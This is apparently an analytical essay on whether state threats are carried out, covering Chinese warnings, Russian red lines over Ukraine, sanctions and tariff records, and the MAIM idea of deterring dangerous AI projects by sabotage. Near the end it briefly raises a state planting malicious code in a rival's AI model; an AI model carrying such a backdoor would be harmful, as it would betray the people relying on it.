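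This is the clearest case in the record of a threat being wrongly dismissed, but on 3 October there was no firm decision for Washington to detect. China's leaders were still arguing when Zhou spoke to Panikkar, and they did not finally settle the matter until mid-October. It is also uncertain whether stopping at the parallel would have kept China out. The historian Chen Jian has argued that Mao had wider aims in Korea than protecting his border.

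### The language of Chinese warnings

China has continued to give warnings before using force. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, describes a system with two parts, the source of the warning and its content. The table shows the study's ranking of sources since Mao.

| Rank | Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily*, the party newspaper |
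|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Second | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | "Commentator" article |
| Third | Minister or head of a central party department | Statement by a Foreign Ministry spokesman | "Observer" article |
| Lowest | Provincial governor or party chief | Remark at a press briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

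China's warnings use stock phrases that vary in severity. Telling a rival that it is "playing with fire" is among the mildest. Reminders that Chinese restraint is not weakness are stronger, followed by statements that China "cannot stand idly by" and then that its "forbearance has limits". A warning not to complain later that China gave no clear notice is among the most severe. Godwin and Miller think the source matters more than the phrase, because minor officials and newspapers use the same vocabulary all the time.

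In the conflict with Vietnam, both scales rose together. In July 1978 local Chinese officials protested about border incidents. On 10 November, a week after Vietnam signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, *People's Daily* told Hanoi in an editorial not to "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings". On 25 December, as Vietnam invaded Cambodia, it said in another editorial that Hanoi had "gone far enough" and should not complain later. China attacked 54 days later, on 17 February 1979. Similar warnings had escalated for more than a year before China's war with India in October 1962.

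In these two cases and in Korea, China issued high-level warnings and openly massed troops, and all three times it attacked when the target carried on. But Godwin and Miller worked backwards from known wars, so their method could fit those wars and still raise many false alarms.

In July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations. Over the next two months Chinese warnings reached their highest level since the Cold War. The Foreign Ministry spoke of an "abyss of war", and the *People's Daily* revived the "observer" article, a format it had not used since the 1960s. China did not attack, and the warnings stopped in mid-September, after President Clinton had reaffirmed that the United States recognised one China and Taiwan had failed in a bid for a United Nations seat. It is unclear whether Beijing was bluffing or had got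 enough of what it wanted.

A warning can also make clear that an attack is coming without revealing its details. In 1979 Vietnam knew that China would attack, but not when or where. Godwin and Miller point out that the troops China moves as a signal are then in place to attack by surprise.

### "Final warnings" and Taiwan

China's reputation for empty threats comes largely from a different kind of warning, the numbered "serious warnings" about American ships and aircraft near its coast that Beijing began issuing in September 1958. It issued hundreds without going to war over any of them, and "China's final warning" became a Russian expression for a threat that means nothing. Delaney worries about this habit of repeating empty warnings.

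Counting all these warnings together would be badly misleading. If 500 routine protests led to no attacks and three top-level warnings led to three, the pooled rate would be 0.6%, even though the rate for top-level warnings was 100%. China also rarely threatened anything specific in its routine protests, so most of them contained no threat it could carry out.

Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, when she was speaker of the US House of Representatives, falls between these extremes. Days before she arrived, President Xi Jinping told President Joe Biden that those who play with fire will perish by it. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the army would not "sit idly by". Hu Xijin, a well-known nationalist commentator, suggested that China could shoot down her plane, but he held no position that would put him on Godwin and Miller's scale.

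Pelosi landed on 2 August and left safely the next day. China then held several days of live-fire exercises around Taiwan, fired ballistic missiles over and around the island, and cut off several channels of military contact with the United States. Officials had promised only strong countermeasures, and they delivered them, though anyone who expected China to stop the visit by force would count the warning as a bluff. The scale worked fairly well here, since Xi was the highest possible source but his phrase came from the bottom of the list.

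China has held several more large exercises around Taiwan since then, including two in 2024 and two in 2025. The last began on 29 December 2025, soon after the United States announced a large arms sale to Taiwan. In a sense, each exercise carries out a threat, but it also makes the next concentration of ships and aircraft look more routine, as Egypt's exercises near the Suez Canal did for its military buildup before it attacked Israel in October 1973.

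China has also used economic pressure. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China demanded a retraction. When she refused, China discouraged travel to Japan and stopped seafood imports, and in January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses.

### Russia's demands of December 2021

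On 17 December 2021, with a large army near Ukraine, Russia published two draft treaties that would have barred Ukraine from NATO and made the alliance withdraw forces from countries that had joined since 1997. Four days later President Vladimir Putin promised "military-technical" measures if the West kept up what he called its aggressive line. He did not say what these were, and his officials denied any plan to invade.

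The American and British governments concluded that Putin would probably attack Ukraine, and they published much of their intelligence. Biden had sent the CIA director to Moscow in November 2021 to warn Putin against attacking, and he threatened severe sanctions. On 18 February 2022, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade.

Other governments doubted that Russia would invade. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine complained in January that foreign warnings were causing panic, though he also had Ukraine's economy to protect. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said French analysts had expected that conquering Ukraine would harm Russia so severely that it would choose another option.

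Burkhard's analysts were largely right about how much Russia would lose by invading, but like Acheson, they wrongly assumed that the other side had made the same calculation. Past false alarms also encouraged doubt. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then announced a withdrawal, and many Europeans remembered the faulty American intelligence on Iraq. The Americans, for their part, wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

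The French and German governments therefore made a false negative error, because they didn't believe a threat that was real. The U.S. government believed it but still rejected Russia's main demands. A government may defy a threat it believes because giving in would mean giving up too much or, as in this case, because others would suffer most of the damage.

### Red lines over arms for Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences never seen in their history. Western governments then sent Ukraine one type of weapon after another, often despite a specific Russian warning.

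| Weapon or permission | Russian warning | What Russia did after the West went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Western tanks, January 2023 | The speaker of parliament said that offensive weapons for Kyiv would lead to a global catastrophe | Continued missile attacks on Ukraine |
| F-16 fighters, promised in 2023 and delivered from summer 2024 | A deputy foreign minister spoke of "colossal risks" to the West | Attacked Ukrainian airfields |
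| Longer-range American missiles, first used in October 2023 | In September 2022 the Foreign Ministry said they would cross a "red line" and make Washington a party to the war | No open attack on the United States |
| Strikes inside Russia with those missiles, November 2024 | In September 2024 Putin said this would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia | Loosened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro |

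If these warnings threatened open war with the suppliers, none of the four was carried out. But most of them did not quite threaten that, because calling a country a party to the war claims a right to attack it without promising to do so. The missile fired at Dnipro is best scored as a partial response, since it was new and could carry nuclear warheads, but it hit Ukraine, which Russia was already bombing.

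This rate understates the effect of the warnings, because the table leaves out cases in which the West held back. The United States withheld the longest-range version of the missiles until 2024, partly for fear of escalation. NATO refused to enforce a no-fly zone, which Putin had said would count as joining the war, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz never sent Germany's Taurus cruise missiles. In October 2025, after another warning from Putin, Trump decided against supplying Tomahawk missiles.

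Russia may also have responded covertly. In March 2024 arsonists burned a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine, and a British court later convicted men who had acted for the Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary organisation. That July, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight depots in Germany, Britain and Poland. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence and suspected that the fires were a rehearsal for attacks on cargo planes. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used to supply Ukraine, and Poland blamed Russia. Russia denies involvement.

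Each of these attacks is hard to connect to a particular red line. They may have been meant to punish arms deliveries in general, or to disrupt them. Russia's explicit warnings pointed to open retaliation, so the sabotage carried them out at most partially and deniably. It is much better evidence that a nuclear power is willing to sabotage targets in other nuclear powers and their allies, since Russia has probably been doing so for years while avoiding open attacks on them.

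### Which signals to believe

Audience cost theory implies that public threats are more believable than private ones. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested this on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when Khrushchev issued two ultimatums. They collected more than 18,000 documents: State Department cables for private Soviet messages, translated broadcasts and press releases for public ones, and White House papers for what American leaders believed.

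The researchers classified about 1,900 short passages by hand, according to whether each expressed Soviet willingness to use force, then trained a statistical model on these to classify the rest. They also used newspaper reports to list 91 hostile acts, 81 of which were delays to military convoys or other transport. They then tested whether White House papers showed more concern in weeks with more threats or hostile acts.

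| One additional signal | Estimated change in White House papers showing concern |
|---|---|
| Hostile act | 4% to 16% more |
| Private threat by a senior official | 2% to 8% more |
| Public threat by a senior official | 1% to 3% more, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect |

The ranges cover short-term and long-term effects, with and without adjustment for other influences such as American elections. Katagiri and Min attribute the weak effect of public threats to noise. Soviet leaders spoke to many audiences at once in public, and their public statements varied more in how threatening they were than their private messages did.

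The study measures what alarmed the White House, not what Moscow would do. Khrushchev never enforced either ultimatum, so some of the private threats that worried American officials most were probably bluffs. Private threats may also have caused more alarm partly because a diplomat's cable is more likely to reach a president's staff than a radio broadcast is. Zhou, the Chinese premier, sent a private warning in 1950, but it did not change American policy, partly because officials distrusted the man who carried it.

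Troop movements predicted war better, but they also produced false alarms. China massed troops before it fought in Korea and Vietnam, and Russia did the same before it invaded Ukraine. When Russia warned the West against sending Ukraine tanks and missiles, it made no visible preparations for a war with NATO. Yet the Soviet Union moved bombers towards China in 1969 without striking its nuclear sites, and the Russian build-up of spring 2021 ended without an invasion. Preparations that would be wasted in a bluff are more informative than the number of troops. In January 2022, for example, American officials reported that Russia was moving blood supplies for the wounded towards Ukraine.

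The precision of Russia's warnings was a poor guide to what it would do. Its vague threat of "military-technical" measures was followed by the largest war in Europe since 1945, while its much clearer red line on long-range missiles led to no attack on the United States.

The balance between the interests at stake and the risks of acting fits the outcomes best. China and Russia used force on their own borders, over territory or neighbouring governments that their leaders considered vital. Russia would have had to attack a nuclear-armed alliance to punish the West openly for arming Ukraine. Korea only partly fits this pattern. In 1950 China attacked American troops even though the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none, but it did so on Korean soil and did not attack American territory. Godwin and Miller note that China has avoided direct war with the United States ever since,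 but warn that this restraint might not extend to Taiwan, which some Chinese believe matters little to Washington.

A state's interests are easier to judge afterwards than at the time. Acheson also reasoned from China's interests in 1950 and concluded that China would stay out of the war. Clubb was more accurate because he considered how the advance would look from Beijing. On 30 September, before Zhou had spoken to Panikkar, Clubb warned that China's leaders might see the advance as a serious threat to their regime.

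## Threats of sanctions and tariffs

In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies also made threats, of sanctions rather than war. Governments often try economic pressure first because it costs them less than force and can be reversed. In 1994, for example, Washington sought United Nations sanctions on North Korea while keeping its plan to bomb Yongbyon in reserve. Governments also threaten sanctions far more often than they issue military ultimatums, so there are hundreds of cases to count.

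### The sanctions record

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases in which one or more governments threatened or imposed sanctions to change another country's policy. Its definition of sanctions covers tariffs, embargoes, asset freezes and cuts in aid. To make a threat, an official need only name the offending behaviour and say that sanctions are possible. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60%) and only threatened them in the other 567. The United States was the main country threatening or imposing sanctions in almost half of all cases, and nearly half were purely trade disputes.

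The 60% does not measure how often senders followed through on threats, because some senders imposed sanctions without warning and some targets gave in to the threat. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, followed 625 threats from the same data step by step. Targets gave in, fully or partly, to 134 of them (21%). Senders carried out 285 of the 491 threats that failed, a follow-through rate of 58%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since the 491 include disputes that ended in a negotiated settlement, which left the sender no reason to act.

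How often sanctions succeed depends on what counts as success. In the 1,024 cases for which Morgan and colleagues have a known outcome, targets gave in at least partly 37.5% of the time. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the rate to 56%, but the sender usually concedes something in a settlement too. By the stricter measure, joint efforts by several countries succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for a country acting alone.

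### Whether the best sanctions are the ones nobody imposes

Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would give in under sanctions does better to give in before they start. Governments that threaten sanctions therefore end up imposing them mainly on targets that will hold out. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argued on these grounds that researchers who study only imposed sanctions see most of the failures and miss most of the successes.

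To test this, Drezner used 195 American threats over trade barriers, labour rights and environmental rules. Formal procedures in these areas leave a record of a threat even when it works. The United States won significant concessions in 67% of the cases that ended without sanctions and 42% of the cases in which it imposed them. The gap appeared in all three groups, though for trade alone it narrowly missed statistical significance even by a lenient standard.

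The 67% leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions, so it is not the chance that a threat will work. The table compares rates recalculated from Drezner's counts with those from the larger dataset.

| | Drezner | Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|
| Target gave in to the threat | 90 of 195 (46%) | 134 of 625 (21%) |
| Sender imposed sanctions after the threat failed | 60 of 105 (57%) | 285 of 491 (58%) |
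| Target gave in after sanctions began | 25 of 60 (42%) | 93 of 285 (33%) |
| Success rate among cases that ended without sanctions | 90 of 135 (67%) | 134 of 340 (39%) |
| Share of all successes that came before sanctions | 90 of 115 (78%) | 134 of 227 (59%) |

In both sets, most of the successes came before any sanctions were imposed, which supports Drezner's main point. But in the larger set, threats were less likely to work than imposed sanctions. The threats Drezner studied came out of formal American procedures and mostly concerned regulation, while the larger set includes vague warnings and security disputes. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats with a clear demand were considerably more likely to succeed.

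Morgan and Kobayashi also doubt Drezner's explanation. If targets calculated the way he describes, they should give in more readily when the issue matters a great deal to the sender. Morgan and Kobayashi found the opposite for disputes over military action, territory and weapons supplies, which they assumed senders care about most. This test is weaker than it looks, because they also classed all three issues as especially important to the target. Targets may have resisted because they cared more about these issues, even if they took the sender's interests into account.

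Their own explanation is that sanctions mostly impose a one-time cost on the target's firms, which have to adjust. If sanctions cut off $3 million of trade a year, the target does not lose $3 million every year, because its firms find other customers or other work. Once firms have paid to adjust, the government has little to gain by giving in, and lifting the sanctions may not bring the old business back. A country might therefore yield to the threat of sanctions but hold out indefinitely once they begin.

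### Whether backing down invites defiance

Peterson's *Sending a Message* examines whether countries threatened with American sanctions between 1971 and 2000 considered how the United States had treated other countries. It finds strong evidence that a target was less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against another country, and weaker evidence that a target was more likely to give in if the United States had recently imposed sanctions on another country.

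Given these two results, a government that carries out a threat for the sake of its reputation may avoid a loss without gaining much. According to the University of Virginia, Sechser similarly found that following through on military threats brings few benefits to a state's reputation and has considerable downsides.

Peterson's result, like the statistics on military disputes, does not prove that the earlier retreat caused the later defiance. A war elsewhere or a lack of allied support could explain both the retreat and the defiance.

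### The threats to Russia before the invasion

*Reputations in economic coercion*, a dissertation on sanctions threats, starts from the principle that a threat has to be both credible, meaning the target expects the sender to carry it out, and potent, meaning it would hurt the target more than giving in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invasion is worth 100 to a leader. If he is certain to lose 60 to sanctions, he will still invade. If sanctions would mean a loss of 150 but he thinks there is only a 50% chance of them, he expects to lose 75 and will also invade. A more credible threat could deter him in the second case but not in the first.

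In the winter of 2021–22, Western governments worked hard to make their threats of sanctions against Russia credible. On 7 December President Joe Biden told Vladimir Putin in a video call that an attack on Ukraine would bring strong economic measures. Biden's national security adviser said these would include steps the United States had not taken in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. A few days later, the G7 foreign ministers promised "massive consequences". In January American officials described planned limits on technology exports to Russia, and on 7 February Biden said an invasion would end Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia to Germany.

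Western governments carried out these threats quickly. Germany suspended approval of the pipeline on 22 February, after Putin recognised two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent. When the full invasion began two days later, the United States sanctioned Russia's largest banks and restricted technology exports. Within a week Western governments had also frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. They had not threatened to stop buying Russian oil and gas, and at first they kept buying both.

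By the definitions used for military threats, the West clearly followed through and clearly failed to deter Russia. It is less clear whether Moscow fully believed the threat. In March 2022 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that nobody forecasting Western sanctions had imagined the freezing of Russia's reserves, which Western leaders had not threatened in public. The sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea had been fairly mild, so Putin may have expected something similar. If so, he correctly expected sanctions but underestimated their severity, which is a partial false negative about the threat.

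Putin kept fighting after the freeze, when he knew what the sanctions were, which suggests that a more accurate forecast of them would not have stopped him from invading. This evidence is not conclusive, because withdrawing an army is harder for a leader than never sending it. But it makes weak sanctions a better explanation for the failure to deter him than his not believing the threat.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wanted some sanctions imposed before Russia invaded. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, replied that if they were imposed early, they would no longer deter Russia. Sanctions deter only while the target can still avoid them, but holding them back gave Russia months to prepare. *International Economic Sanctions* (2025) lists Russia among the cases where gradual escalation and weak enforcement allowed a target to adapt instead of complying. Russia sold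 more of its oil to India and China, and its economy shrank slightly in 2022 but grew again in 2023.

### American tariff threats

Trump's tariff threats provide many newer cases. Treasury & Risk's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics counted 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between his election in November 2024 and late January 2026. He had carried out about a quarter of them and had withdrawn or not yet imposed 43%. The remaining third were presumably investigations and tariffs that he reduced or imposed in part.

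The "one in four" is a share of all threats, not a follow-through rate. A tariff that Trump dropped in return for a concession counts the same as one he forgot, and an investigation may involve no demand. The comparable share among Morgan and Kobayashi's 625 sanctions threats is 46%, but they count sanctions of any size as imposed. If all the in-between tariffs counted too, Trump's share would be as high as 57%. The count is therefore not enough to show that he bluffs more than earlier governments did.

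Bloomberg's analysts found that Trump tended to retreat from his most dramatic tariff threats, especially those that would have sharply raised the average tariff or endangered a truce with China. His threats over Greenland fit this pattern. He said he would impose tariffs of 10% on several European countries from 1 February 2026, rising to 25% in June. He withdrew the plan after European leaders prepared to retaliate and American stocks and bonds fell, according to NDTV's *Donald Trump Has Threatened To Impose More Tariffs Than He Actually Has*.

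Even a tariff that takes effect may be much smaller than the one announced. NDTV cites a study that estimated importers were paying half the official rate in September 2025, because of exemptions and other gaps. CSIS's *The Emperor’s Wardrobe Malfunction*, a 2026 commentary from a Washington think tank, says that a new 50% tariff on Canada covers less than 5% of imports from there. It adds that Trump quickly forgot a threat to punish Spain for not helping in the war with Iran, and that other countries have learned to expect this.

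Peterson's findings imply that these retreats should make the next target more stubborn. Targets may also doubt that giving in will protect them, and carrying out more threats would not solve that problem. Oren Cass, a conservative economist who has supported Trump's trade policy, asked why a country should make a deal if it can face the same tariff again afterwards. The Europeans had already negotiated a trade agreement when Trump made the Greenland threat. Iraq was in a similar position in 2003, when it had already given up its weapons.

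### Rare earths, October and November 2025

China was better able than Europe to retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. American tariffs on China soon reached 145%, and some carmakers ran short of magnets. In May the two governments agreed to lower most of the tariffs.

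The truce nearly collapsed that autumn. At the end of September the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, many of them Chinese. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and said it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software, both from 1 November.

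Neither side carried out its main threat. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and in November China suspended its October controls for a year. The United States dropped the 100% tariff, suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year and cut another tariff from 20% to 10%. China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

Neither government carried out its threat, but each got part of what it wanted, so these cases don't show whether either was bluffing or how often governments follow through. Both threats were easy to believe because each country had taken a similar step six months earlier and accepted the damage, which is how Delaney expects an escalation ladder to work. Both governments had also set dates weeks ahead, which left time to bargain.

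The suspensions were due to end on 10 November 2026, so they only postponed the dispute. During 2026 the American threat became harder to repeat at such short notice. After courts ruled against Trump's use of emergency powers, his administration began rebuilding its tariffs under Section 301, according to the Atlantic Council's *Trump Tariff Tracker*. That law, also used in many of Drezner's cases, requires an investigation first. Washington already has one it could use. The Congressional Research Service lists an inquiry, opened in October 2025, into whether China kept an earlier trade deal. China still controls most rare-earth refining and faces no comparable legal obstacle, so by late 2026 its threat was probably easier to renew than Washington's.

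### What carries over to military threats

The follow-through rate for sanctions is a poor substitute for the rate for military threats. The 58% for sanctions is lower than the rough 64% to 91% for American military threats that targets defied, even though sanctions are easier to carry out than war. The military cases are few, and some were ultimatums from a government already set on war. But sanctions are also easier to threaten. An official who would never casually threaten an air strike may well mention sanctions at a press conference, and many of those remarks will come to nothing.

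Tariffs are also easier to reverse than military strikes. Washington and Beijing could suspend their measures for a year, but a government cannot undo the bombing of a reactor. A government may therefore impose a tariff to find out how the target responds, while a military attack commits it to dealing with whatever follows.

Sanctions and strikes also differ in what they achieve when the threat alone fails. Most sanctions are punishment, so if the target does not give in, the sender has suffered losses and gained little beyond weakening the target. An air strike on a weapons plant is denial, and can delay the programme even if the target never changes its mind. A government that doubts its threat will persuade anyone therefore has more reason to carry out a strike than to impose sanctions. Export controls are an exception, since they can keep a technology from a rival whether or not the rival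 gives in.

Drezner's selection effect should apply to both kinds of threat. The governments that defy a believable threat tend to be those that care most about the issue or can best bear the damage, so carrying out the threat will often fail to change their minds.

It is less certain that a reputation for using force makes economic threats more believable. When asked about Trump's abandoned tariffs, a White House spokesman pointed to the capture of Nicolás Maduro and the bombing of Iran. But reputations seem to carry over best between similar disputes. European leaders stood firm over Greenland only weeks after American forces seized Maduro.

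## How far the record applies to AI projects

Nearly every threat in the record so far concerned reactors, borders, chemical weapons or trade. The closest cases to an attack on an AI project come from the 2026 war with Iran, in which Iran hit American companies' data centres in the Gulf. Iran gave several reasons, but none was to stop anyone from developing AI.

### Data centres in the 2026 war

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, the second day of the war, and that debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payment services in the region failed. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone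 strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month, but NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* gives no purpose for that attack.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon's Bahrain site to establish its role in American military and intelligence work against Iran, according to Mail.ru's *В КСИР заявили об ударе по дату-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*. The suspicion had some basis, since the American military runs the unclassified version of the AI model Claude on Amazon's cloud, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes. The military has not said whether the attacks affected its operations.

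Later attacks were reprisals. On 2 April, two days after threatening American technology companies, the Guards claimed to have struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain in retaliation for the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026)). In July they said they had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. Bahrain had not confirmed this when Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) appeared.

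Iran also threatened a specific AI project. In early April a general in the Revolutionary Guards promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In Tarre's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026), the threat is conditional on the United States attacking Iran's power plants. Trump called off that attack on 7 April, so the threat was never tested and does not count as a bluff. The attack on the unfinished power plant at Darkhovin arguably met the condition, but Iran may not have regarded an unfinished plant as covered by the warning.

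The Stargate threat targeted an AI project to protect something else, whereas under MAIM the project itself would be the reason for the attack. The sites Iran hit were also in countries without nuclear weapons. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing has so far approached AI the way MAIM predicts.

### How AI projects differ from past targets

Past strikes usually targeted a government's nuclear plant in a country weaker than the attacker. The table shows how six features of a leading AI project would probably change the outcome of a strike.

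| Feature | Effect on follow-through | Errors it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a nuclear-armed great power | Open attacks much less likely, covert ones only somewhat | False negatives about the threat |
| Companies run the project | Less likely at home, more likely at sites in weaker countries | Both errors about the danger |
| Progress is harder to see | Less likely, unless fear of missing something takes over | Both errors about the danger |
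| No single step marks the danger | Later and less certain | False negatives about the danger and the threat |
| Developers can copy and restore software | Less likely for a single attack, more likely to need repeating | False negatives about the danger after an attack |
| The time to act may be short | Less likely without plans made in advance | False positives about the danger if leaders rush, false negatives if they wait |

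### Retaliation and attribution

Wildeford and Delaney argue that fear of retaliation could deter sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also expect sabotage to be hard to attribute, because an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it could never prove who was responsible. This answers the objection about attribution fairly well, and unclaimed attacks even made it easier for Syria and Iran not to hit back. But it doesn't answer the objection about retaliation, since a saboteur still has to fear what the victim will do if it correctly guesses who was responsible.

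The record supports Wildeford and Delaney on open attacks, since states have almost never attacked a nuclear-armed country's nuclear sites. But the suspected Russian arson in Britain and Germany suggests that a state may attempt covert sabotage where it would not attack openly. So a government that knows its rival would not dare to fire missiles might wrongly conclude that the rival would do nothing.

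Enough fear could still overcome this caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. It argues that states would be most likely to take such a risk again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that states will attack a programme they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States also attacked again five months after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote. If Iran is the model, a government should expect to attack more than once, which would be far more dangerous against China or the United States.

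### Companies and civilian services

Delaney treats the United States as a single actor but acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. A government accused of running a dangerous project might honestly deny it and be wrong. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about an AI race, companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Rivals might also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a military one.

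Companies also use the same data centres to serve ordinary customers. An attack on one can stop people from paying for food, which makes it harder to justify than an attack on a remote enrichment plant. But companies also build data centres abroad. Iran could hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain without bombing the United States, and a rival that wanted to show resolve against an American AI company might do the same.

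Private ownership could also make a government less willing to give way. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, suggests that officials may let companies continue because they fear that any intervention would end their country's chance of winning.

### Progress that outsiders cannot measure

Jason Ross Arnold describes the problem of detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. They might also miss a new design that needs far fewer chips. Arnold's example of such a surprise is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that startled American officials in January 2025.

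Arnold gives four reasons to expect errors: chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, progress may come in bursts, many laboratories would need watching, and spying can itself cause a crisis. The last problem is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because a spy who learns how advanced a rival's model is may also learn how to build it. The rival therefore can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

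Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a related objection that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both objections that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They may be right about the cause, but that would not make an attack on the wrong data centre any less of a mistake, so the objection stands. Hendrycks and Khoja's stronger reply is that MAIM could push states to accept inspection.

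Nuclear programmes were also hard to observe, as American mistakes about China and Iraq showed. An AI project's building may be easy to find even if its use remains unknown. This is closer to the problem of Iraq's aluminium tubes, where American intelligence knew about the tubes but misjudged their purpose.

### Red lines for gradual progress

Abecassis doubts that automated AI research can serve as a red line. Once a project crosses it, there may be little time left to respond, and developers can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. An earlier line is hard to draw because models that get better at programming also get better at AI research, and because developers can improve a model considerably after its main training.

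He also finds MAIM circular. The threat of an attack is supposed to make rivals accept inspection, but without inspection nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI until its rival accepted inspection, though he thinks states would resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without an exact red line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They also argue that small acts of sabotage can make the line clear if talks fail to do so.

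The record partly supports this reply. Netanyahu's exact limit on 20% uranium let Iran expand its programme just below it. Russia's threat before it invaded Ukraine was vague but serious. Iran's enrichment also rose gradually, and Israel still attacked, though only after more than a decade, so gradual progress delays follow-through without ruling it out. The circularity is harder to answer, because spying might reveal enough to start the process but could also lead to an attack on the wrong site.

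### Whether sabotage costs enough to deter

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI rather than stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. A delay seems a small loss to a government that believes it is competing for world domination.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr go further, arguing that stopping a project voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 1,000, continuing costs 10, and sabotage stops the project 90% of the time. The state expects to gain 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90 by continuing, compared with nothing if it stops. To remove that gain, sabotage would have to work 99% of the time, or the saboteur would have to add a punishment of 100 whenever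 it stopped the project. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on broader and more dangerous attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. A state under threat would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. They make a good case for sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but in doing so they give up much of the claim that the threat alone will deter one.

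The RAND objection is too strong where the demand is narrow. A company told to stop automated research could still use its chips to serve customers, whereas a missile would destroy the chips. The company would therefore lose much less by complying than by being attacked. If the demand were to give up advanced AI altogether, the objection would hold.

The Gulf attacks show that software can survive the loss of the hardware it runs on. Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). That is longer than the six months Delaney's second premise requires, but customers had moved their work to Amazon sites elsewhere. A trained model is even easier to move than North Korea's plutonium, because its developers can keep copies in several countries at once. An attacker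 could therefore destroy a data centre and wrongly believe that it had ended the project.

Some software damage is hard to undo. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or merely say that it had. If American officials could not disprove the claim, they might hesitate to use the model for military work, so even a false claim could have some of the effect of real sabotage.

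### How much time a rival would have

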